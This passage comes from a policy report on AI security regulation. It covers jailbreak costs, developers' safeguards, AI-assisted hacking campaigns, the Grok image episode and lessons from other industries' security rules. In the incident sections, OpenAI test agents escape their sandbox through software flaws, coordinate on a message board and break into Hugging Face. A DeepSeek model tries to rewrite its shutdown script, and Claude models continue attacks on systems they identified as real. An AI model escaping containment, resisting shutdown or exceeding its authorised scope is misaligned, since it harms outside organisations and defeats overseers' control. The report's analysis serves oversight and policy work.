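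Price is another reason to worry. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attack run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could try once with Opus or about 70 times with the weaker DeepSeek model.

DeepSeek has promised to be more selective about what it releases. On December 3, 2026, it published a policy that requires separate approval for offering a model online and for releasing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company will rate each model in four areas: hacking, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control.

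If DeepSeek's next model is better at hacking than any model people can already download, but not as good as the leading closed models, the company must test it without external filters, reduce the risks, consider a gradual release and get approval from an ethics committee. If the model equals the leading closed models in any of the four areas, DeepSeek may publish the weights only if its analysis shows a safety margin below critical thresholds. A model weaker than the best downloadable one goes through the standard procedure.

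No current rule in China or the United States requires this much before a company releases weights. But the ratings depend on what competitors have released, so each powerful open-weight model from a rival makes it easier for DeepSeek to publish an equally dangerous one. The company also relies on expert judgement instead of fixed limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis for the most capable models, so outsiders will have trouble telling whether a decision was strict or just convenient.

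### Why do some developers do more than others?

American law can't explain the differences between American developers' safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all operate under SB 53 and the same voluntary federal arrangements, yet their results in FAR.AI's tests differed greatly. No rule required Anthropic to build Fable 5's classifiers.

Resources help companies secure their models, but they aren't enough. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, all large or well-funded, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Part of that gap may exist because companies that already cared about safety were more likely to join the forum. Google has much more money than Anthropic, so a shortage of funds can hardly explain why Gemini was so much cheaper to jailbreak.

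Customers reward the kinds of security they can see. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which helps sell the models, but only one described a programme against disloyal insiders. This fits the earlier argument that buyers won't pay for a quality they can't observe.

Customers can also give companies a reason to loosen their safeguards. In the Reuters article *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, Soni and Singh report that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to help contain the OpenAI agent that had broken into its systems. The episode raised fears that American limits on security work would drive customers to Chinese developers. A company that blocks more requests than its rivals may lose the customers who care most about security.

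Concern for its reputation may have influenced DeepSeek's new policy. About a week before the policy appeared, the research group Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters, and in 12% with them. The timing suggests a link, but a company is unlikely to design a new approval process in a week. DeepSeek may equally have been preparing for regulation, since official Chinese guidance had warned in September that users can remove safeguards from open models.

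It is hard to call American developers' security work voluntary too, given expected regulation and direct government pressure. The 2023 commitments were meant to last until binding rules on the same subjects arrived. The two models that held out in FAR.AI's tests, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had both come under government pressure beforehand, so they are poor examples of what companies do without it. But much of the work on Fable 5's safeguards came before the export order, so the order can't explain all of Anthropic's effort.

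### Did companies change when the rules began to apply?

Answering this question would require testing the same developers' safeguards before and after a rule took effect, and comparing them with those of developers the rule didn't cover. In 2025 Wang and colleagues wrote that there was little evidence on how voluntary and mandatory approaches compare, because most of the policies were new.

The safety index allows a rough comparison, since SB 53 took effect between its last two editions. Among the five American companies, one grade rose, two fell and two stayed the same. Among the three Chinese companies, two grades fell and one stayed the same. The American group did slightly better, but with only eight companies this could easily be chance. The institute also added two indicators between the editions, on safety incidents and military use, which could have lowered some grades regardless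 of the law.

The evidence is clearer that the rules changed what companies write. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. It criticizes these frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who can stop a release. Since SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, companies may simply have done what the law required.

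The British institute probably has the best data for a proper study, because it has been timing its attacks on leading models for years. If it published those times with the dates and the developers' names, outsiders could see whether safeguards became harder to beat after August 2025, when the EU duties began, or after August 2026, when the Commission could first enforce them. But the institute depends on the same companies for access, so it has a reason to withhold their names.

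## What harm has followed where safeguards were weak?

Criminals and spies have used AI models to steal data on a large scale, and a chatbot produced millions of sexualised images in a few days. It is much harder to show that any of this happened because a government weakened a rule.

### Hackers using deployed models

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude for several intrusions at once. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes the campaign as a fundamental change in how skilled attackers use AI. Within a year, the company was seeing criminals and lone individuals work the same way.

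Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents altered the malware until it went undetected. By automating these changes, the group avoided the delay that detection used to cause attackers.

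Other users appeared to belong to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. One of them broke into a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers, using AI agents for nearly all the work.

The models involved, Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, had safeguards, but these failed or acted too late. Monitoring eventually caught the attackers, but often after they had obtained the data. In one case a thief ran attacks for about three weeks using an access key stolen through a victim's software suppliers. An identity check would not have exposed the thief, because the key belonged to an honest customer.

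Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, which have much stronger safeguards. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the public had access to Fable 5 for only about two months of the period, Mythos was available only to selected organisations, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

Nobody knows how common such attacks are. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI to write malware, and 6.5% had used it to move around inside networks they had already breached, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. A ban doesn't mean that anyone was harmed. The law firm notes that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more capable attackers may choose open-weight models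 to avoid being monitored.

The intrusions were already crimes under ordinary hacking laws, but the rules for the developer were weaker. For most of the period, the European Commission couldn't yet enforce the EU's requirements for developers, and California's SB 53 generally doesn't require developers to report data thefts that injure nobody.

### Grok's images

xAI's chatbot Grok has an account on the social network X. Users can ask it to alter a photograph, and it posts the result in public. In late December 2025 they began asking it to undress women and children. Between December 31 and January 8, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported for the New York Times.

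The newspaper used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the total were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023, studied a random sample of 20,000 and estimated that about 3 million were sexualised images of women, men or children. Its sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to roughly 23,000 in the total. Because 101 is a small count, sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

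The group's total includes people in underwear or swimwear, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Many of the pictures would therefore be legal in most places, and the definition didn't require that the person be real or have objected. Even so, the total is far larger than the 43,000 fake sexual videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest sites for them, hosted at its peak.

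The missing safeguard was simple. On January 8, X restricted Grok's image tool to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week, X announced that Grok's account would no longer make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis, though it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither limit covered Grok's own app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

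British law already covered part of this. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* records that X's duties on illegal content had been in force since March 2025. But the law mainly covers what spreads on a platform, and it limits Ofcom's power over images that a standalone chatbot creates. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* (2026) reports that Ofcom's case therefore left out xAI, the company that built the tool.

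Ofcom must also issue a provisional decision and hear the company's reply before it can rule. Nine months later the case was still open, and on October 14 the regulator narrowed it to illegal content and the handling of complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a case under the EU's own platform law on January 26, more than two weeks after X's first restriction. Some governments moved faster and banned Grok altogether, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). The EU's new ban on AI systems that make such images took effect only in December.

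### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in November. Binance says the intruders had prepared for months. A tampered software download, a fake recruitment process and the company's internal AI tools helped them reach the computers of the engineers who look after its wallets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that unauthorised withdrawals then ran for nearly four hours. Binance had replenished 98% of the affected assets by October 31, but this does not mean it recovered them from the thieves.

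Sources disagree about how much AI was at fault. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames staff who wrote software by describing it to an AI. The security executive Ori Segal disagreed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. In his view, only the hijacked tool, which was Binance's own AI, was new, and the other steps needed no AI.

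Segal's reading fits the known steps better. A fake job interview works by deceiving a person, whatever software that person uses. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the company rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials linked to the affected engineers, repairs that also suggest an ordinary problem with access. The AI tool still mattered, because a tool that can act across many internal systems gives an intruder a quick route through them. Other companies face such attacks too. Anthropic lists prompt injection against companies' own AI installations among the methods of opportunistic criminals.

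Rules for frontier developers barely apply to this case, in which nobody had released a dangerous model and no customer had misused one. The most relevant advice is the principle of limited permissions in Britain's voluntary code. A duty to limit permissions would fit more naturally in ordinary security rules for financial companies.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

OpenAI's own AI agents carried out the break-ins of summer 2026, with no outside attacker involved. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. Agents looked for the answers to these outside the test environment, which they escaped through previously unknown software flaws, and left each other messages on an improvised board. About 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local, a San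 Francisco news site.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a team at OpenAI had noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

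That news led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude had got into the real systems of three organisations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a testing company, had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems.

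Of the three models involved, Opus 4.7 identified its target as real and continued, Mythos 5 judged that its target was probably real but then reasoned its way to the opposite conclusion, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports a similar incident involving Meta after another misconfiguration by Irregular.

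Both OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off safeguards that their customers' models have, as developers often do when they test a model's underlying ability, which makes containing the test much more important. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure with ChatGPT's normal setup. It also says that OpenAI's current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI may have improved that system since the break-in, and its staff had already let one alarm pass in June.

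Rules that depend on a model's release mostly did not cover these cases. A California official told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Since nobody was hurt, the law would have required a report only if the agents' conduct met its test of deception and catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a company may not be able to establish either before an investigation.

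OpenAI filed a report in Europe about an earlier episode in which its agents took over a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, although the AI Act's exemption for testing may cover such cases. Most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face case comes from OpenAI and from outside researchers it gave access to. Those researchers could study only 18 days of activity and agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

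### Would stricter rules have helped?

The answers below are judgements about what probably would have happened, and a badly enforced rule would have done less.

| Case | A stricter rule that might have helped | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers using Claude | Outside tests of safeguards and minimum standards for monitoring | Shortened some campaigns, prevented few |
| Grok's images | Abuse testing before an image tool goes public | Prevented most of the public images |
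| Binance | Limits on what an internal AI tool can reach | Perhaps slowed the thieves |
| Escaped test agents | Isolation checks and live monitoring for hacking tests | Probably prevented several break-ins |
| Escaped test agents | A duty to report escapes, even without injuries | Brought them to light sooner |

Stronger safeguards would not necessarily have prevented the intrusions, because some of the attackers would have moved to an open-weight model. Switching would still have taken them time, and the less skilled might have given up.

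The case for a rule is strongest with Grok, because the company showed it could add the block within about two weeks. A rule would have kept the tool off a large social network, where anyone could use it for free and the victims' acquaintances could see the results. It would not have ended the abuse, because other tools for making such images existed.

Scott Wiener believes that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He has an interest in saying so, and the bill could have covered the incident without preventing it. Its shutdown requirement would have added little, because OpenAI could already stop its tests but didn't realise it needed to. The yearly audits might have helped more if an auditor had asked why the monitors used on other work were not running on hacking tests. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants SB 53 strengthened, according to The Next Web's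 *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Some stricter rules could have added to the danger. If a law required developers to test models' hacking ability, they would run models with safeguards off more often, so the law should also say how developers must contain those tests.

Reporting an incident can help other companies find their own, even though the report comes after the damage. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found all three of its own incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. If someone had found and reported it then, other customers of the same testing company could have checked their connections months earlier.

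### Why it is hard to blame a repeal

No published study ties a rise in harm to the repeal, delay or narrowing of a particular AI security rule. Such a study would be very difficult to do, so the lack of one doesn't show that weakening rules is harmless.

Many of the weakened rules never took effect, so researchers have no period under the stronger rules to use for comparison. SB 1047 never became law, New York's lawmakers cut back the RAISE Act before it took effect, and the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems before they began. Biden's Executive Order 14110 was in force for a little over a year, but it required only reports, so its repeal could have contributed to an intrusion only indirectly.

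Models also improved so fast in these years that attacks would probably have increased under any rules. Researchers would normally isolate the effect of the rules by comparing places that changed them with places that didn't, but this works badly for AI because a thief in one country can use a model from a second to rob a company in a third.

These harms are also hard to count. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the break-ins. Companies' reports to California are closed to public records requests, and the state won't publish its first summary until 2027 (CalMatters, 2025). Much of the remaining evidence comes from developers who choose to publish it, so a company that looks hard for misuse can appear to have more of it than a rival that doesn't look.

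Cutting a reporting duty makes this worse, because it may increase harm while also removing some of the records. If true incidents rose from 100 a year to 150 after a repeal, while the share that companies report fell from 40% to 20%, the official count would drop from 40 to 30, and the repeal would appear to have reduced incidents.

The Grok episode comes closest to a usable measurement, because outsiders could count the images each day and knew exactly when X changed its settings. But some users might have lost interest anyway, and the count excludes images that people made privately in the app. X also chose to make the change itself, so the fall in numbers is evidence about a safeguard and only indirectly about a law.

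## What happened when other industries gained or lost security rules?

Security rules for AI are too new for anyone to have measured their effects properly, but nuclear plants, chemical plants and hospitals have had security rules for much longer. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares American security rules in these and other industries. It identifies four elements that rules need: a body with the authority, staff and expertise to run them, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties or lost benefits for companies that don't comply. If one of these is weak, fewer companies comply and more gaps remain.

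The office that enforces health privacy rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60, while complaints and data breaches rose. The payment card industry requires shops that take cards to scan their systems for flaws, but some of the scanning tools missed well-known flaws, so shops with serious weaknesses still received certificates. The auditors that AI companies promised to hire under the White House Accord could also miss serious flaws if they don't know how to look for a jailbreak or a way to reach the model's weights.

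Mitch and colleagues then sketch three sets of rules for AI developers, plus a fourth option that relies on voluntary cooperation.

| Option | Who would run it | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding standards for developers of high-risk models | A new institute in the Commerce Department, under a new statute | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation to sell AI to federal agencies | An extension of FedRAMP | Medium | Medium | Medium |
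| Certification by the industry | A consortium of companies and other interested groups | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | The companies | Low | Low | Light |

Under the binding standards, officials would inspect developers, try to break into their systems and, if necessary, suspend their operations. The standards would also require protection against foreign states, which the EU's Code of Practice doesn't expressly require. Current US federal policy is closest to the last row.

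The ratings are the researchers' judgements. The researchers could not say which approach works best because there was too little public data on how secure companies were under each set of rules. They also interviewed few current employees of AI companies.

### The chemical security programme that expired

The Department of Homeland Security set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, or CFATS, in 2007 to keep dangerous chemicals away from terrorists. By 2023, about 45,000 American facilities handled hazardous chemicals, and the programme classed some 3,200 of them as high-risk. Each high-risk facility had to write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, covering areas such as fences, access and computer security. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, aimed to inspect each one every two years and could order it to fix problems. The facilities also had to make sure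 that staff and unescorted visitors with access to sensitive areas were not on the government's terrorist watchlist.

Congress had to renew the programme periodically. The House voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but a Senate attempt to bring up the bill failed on July 26, 2023, according to the American Coatings Association's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Update*. The programme's legal authority ended two days later. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, had argued that it was redundant, inefficient and too burdensome for small companies, 3E reports. He had a point about inefficiency, since Mitch and colleagues note that the department had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in over a decade.

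But many of the companies wanted the rule back. A trade association of chemical distributors, 98% of whose members are small businesses, supported renewal. The American Chemistry Council's *National Chemical Security Program Vital to Combating Terrorism* describes a January 2024 survey in which 96% of member companies wanted to restore the programme. More than half said they had no other adequate way to vet staff, because private companies can't search the watchlist.

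CISA estimated that each month without the CFATS programme meant 160 missed inspections and 9,000 people not vetted, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023). By February 2024, more than 750 facilities had missed an inspection, according to the law firm Williams Mullen's *EPA Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Lapse* (2024). Since 35% of inspections usually found a security gap, more than 260 of these facilities probably had gaps that government inspectors had not seen.

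That estimate assumes that uninspected plants are as secure as inspected ones used to be. The true number could be higher if managers who no longer expect inspections neglect security, or lower if managers find and fix gaps themselves.

*Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, gives the most recent account. The vetting programme had checked about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist. If CISA had kept checking 9,000 names a month until early December 2026, it would have vetted another 360,000 people and, at the same rate, found about nine more matches. A match doesn't mean that the person was planning an attack. But the vetting cost the government only about $500,000 a year, or roughly $300,000 per match, which is cheap compared with the damage one hostile employee could do at a chemical plant.

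CISA still offers voluntary help through its ChemLock programme, which the administration's 2026 budget proposed to eliminate, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026). CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later, and the agency has stopped most ChemLock site assessments. Companies told GAO that they had lost contacts with whom they could discuss weaknesses without fear of punishment. GAO recommended offering voluntary vetting, but the Department of Homeland Security disagreed, partly because this would be legally difficult without the old regulations.

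GAO doesn't report any terrorist attack on a chemical plant since the lapse, but such attacks are so rare that this is weak evidence that the lapse didn't raise the risk. If, to use invented numbers, the lapse doubled the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 2%, there would still be a 93% chance of no attack in the first three years and four months.

Inspection results would be a better measure, but nobody is inspecting. CISA has not assessed the effects of the lapse, and GAO found that the agency no longer keeps its old inspection data in a reliable form. Ending the programme therefore removed most of the evidence about whether it had worked. The repeal of Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers had a similar but smaller effect.

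The vetting problem applies most directly to AI. A disloyal employee can steal a model's weights, and a developer can't search intelligence files to check whether an applicant works for a foreign government. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to government vetting. Unlike most security rules, this would give companies something they can't buy.

### Breach notification laws and identity theft

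California's data breach notification law took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every US state had one. These laws require organisations to tell people when someone has stolen or exposed their personal data. People can then protect themselves, for example by blocking new loans in their name. The laws also give companies a reason to improve their security, because a breach becomes expensive and embarrassing.

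States adopted data breach disclosure laws at different times, so researchers can estimate the laws' effects by comparing states. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) uses identity theft reports made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to compare changes in states that had adopted a law with changes in states that had not. If reports rose by 10% in states with a law and by 16% in states without one, for instance, the estimated effect of the law would be a reduction of about six percentage points. The paper also adjusts for differences in income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud.

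Romanosky and colleagues found that data breach notification laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. A draft of their study put the reduction at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. An even earlier version, using data only up to 2007, put it at just 2%, according to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. The effect is probably real but small. One reason it is small is that criminals also get personal data from stolen wallets, discarded post and fake emails, which these laws don't affect.

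The draft found no extra benefit from stricter laws, but a later study, *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024), found differences between kinds of law. It compared each state with a weighted mix of other states whose identity theft rates had followed a similar path before the law changed.

| What the state required | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic notification of the people affected | 5.6% fewer |
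| Notification of a state regulator as well | 9.6% fewer |
| Notification of credit reporting agencies as well | 7.7% fewer |
| A fixed deadline for notification | 9.3% fewer |
| Notification even when the stolen data was encrypted | About 10% fewer |
| Notification even when the company thought the risk was low | About 5% more |

One possible explanation for the last row is that people start to ignore notices when they receive too many. Kesari acknowledges that a national company may improve its security everywhere to satisfy one state, which weakens the estimates by blurring the comparison between states.

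For AI, these results suggest that requiring companies to report incidents to a regulator by a fixed deadline, as the EU's Code of Practice does, is better than the AI Act's vaguer "without undue delay". They also suggest limiting reports to serious incidents. But notification laws work partly by letting victims protect themselves, which is much harder with AI. Someone whose card number has been stolen can cancel the card. If thieves copy a model's weights, a regulator can warn hospitals and banks to expect attacks, but nobody can disable the thieves' copy.

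### Studies that found no benefit

*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Greenwood and Vaaler, 2023) found no decrease in the number or size of breaches after states adopted notification laws, and no later decrease in misuse of the stolen data. The result held across different types of company, breach and law. Greenwood and Vaaler suggest that the laws may have failed because of inconsistent standards and poor public information, and that a federal law might work better.

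It is hard to judge a notification law by counting breaches, because the law itself brings hidden breaches to light. But this doesn't explain why Greenwood and Vaaler found no fall in misuse, so their study is still serious evidence against the laws. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, in contrast, found that companies subject to the laws had fewer breaches and were more likely to appoint executives with computing expertise and repair weaknesses in their systems.

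Another study tested whether customers punish a careless company. In 2014, criminals stole 56 million card numbers from the American hardware chain Home Depot. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, examined card sales at 302 of the chain's stores over 20 weeks. They expected the biggest losses at the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival, because customers there could easily switch. They found no difference between these and the other 114 stores.

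The study covers one company and one bank's debit cards, and its margin of error is wide enough that sales could have fallen by more than 10%. Visits, which it measured more precisely, didn't noticeably fall either. If customers won't drive three miles to avoid a shop that lost their card numbers, few will probably leave an AI developer over a theft that harms strangers. That would make publicity alone a weak penalty, which matters for laws such as California's SB 53 that rely heavily on disclosure.

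Rules may also add little for organisations that already manage security well. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) studied 243 hospitals and found that compliance had no effect on actual security at hospitals with mature security operations. Some of the largest AI developers may resemble those mature hospitals, though even a well-run company may not spend enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

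### Pipelines and the power grid

Before May 2021, American pipeline companies could choose whether to follow cybersecurity guidelines from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). That month, criminals broke into Colonial Pipeline's computers through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. The company shut down the main fuel pipeline to the East Coast for several days, and drivers queued for petrol.

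Within three weeks, the TSA ordered operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, appoint a security coordinator and review their defences. In July 2021 it added specific measures against ransomware. Operators complained that some of these didn't suit industrial equipment, and a year later the TSA rewrote the order to set required outcomes and let each company propose how to meet them. The change supports the case for flexible rules, but also shows that an agency can begin with a detailed order in an emergency and correct it later.

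The effect on attacks is hard to measure. Pipeline companies did not have to report incidents to the TSA's standard before 2021, so there is no reliable earlier count. The best evidence is the Colonial break-in, since a rule requiring a second login check would have closed the route the criminals used.

The power industry took four decades to make the same change. After a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States, utilities set up a council with voluntary standards. Some utilities didn't fully follow them, and the council asked for legal powers. Congress made binding standards possible in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout. Mitch and colleagues explain that one careless utility can endanger the whole grid, much as one airline's unchecked baggage can endanger another airline in Kunreuther and Heal's model. AI developers endanger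 each other less, because one developer's weak safeguards mostly hurt the public.

The TSA could act within weeks because it already had legal power to issue emergency orders. Progress was much slower where officials had to write a new regulation. In 2022, Congress told CISA to issue a final rule by October 2025 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. CISA sent the rule to the White House for review a year after that deadline, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Sends CIRCIA Reporting Final Rule to OMB* (2026). Such a delay matters more in AI because models change much faster than pipelines.

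### How far do these cases apply to AI?

The reasons for regulating security are similar for chemical facilities and AI developers. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a facility that uses high-risk chemicals. Few of them are its customers, and they can't inspect its locks or staff records. A hospital likewise can't inspect the servers of an AI developer whose stolen model might be used against the hospital.

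A gap in the rules could do more lasting damage in AI, however. If Congress restored the chemical programme, inspectors could return to the same plants and order the same repairs. An AI developer that neglected its security for three months could have its model weights stolen, and a later rule would not get them back. A later rule could not recall published weights either. A dangerous model becomes less valuable to attackers as defences improve and newer models appear, but attackers could do a lot of harm before then.

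Rules also have less reach in AI. The United States can inspect chemical plants on its own soil, but someone in Ohio can download a model from a developer in Beijing.

AI also has very few frontier developers, which makes a rule's effects hard to measure. The identity theft studies could compare 50 states over many years, but in a study of about a dozen AI companies, one unusual developer could change the result.

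But a small industry is easier to inspect. The agency that oversees companies with access to classified information carried out more than 4,600 security reviews in the 2025 financial year and recorded over 800 violations, according to GAO's *Improved Risk Management and Stakeholder Engagement Needed* (2026). It spent about $160 million on this work, or roughly $35,000 per review. Even if reviewing a frontier developer cost 20 times as much, reviewing a dozen a year would cost about $8.4 million. That would take up most of CAISI's $10 million annual budget and leave the centre little money for testing models.
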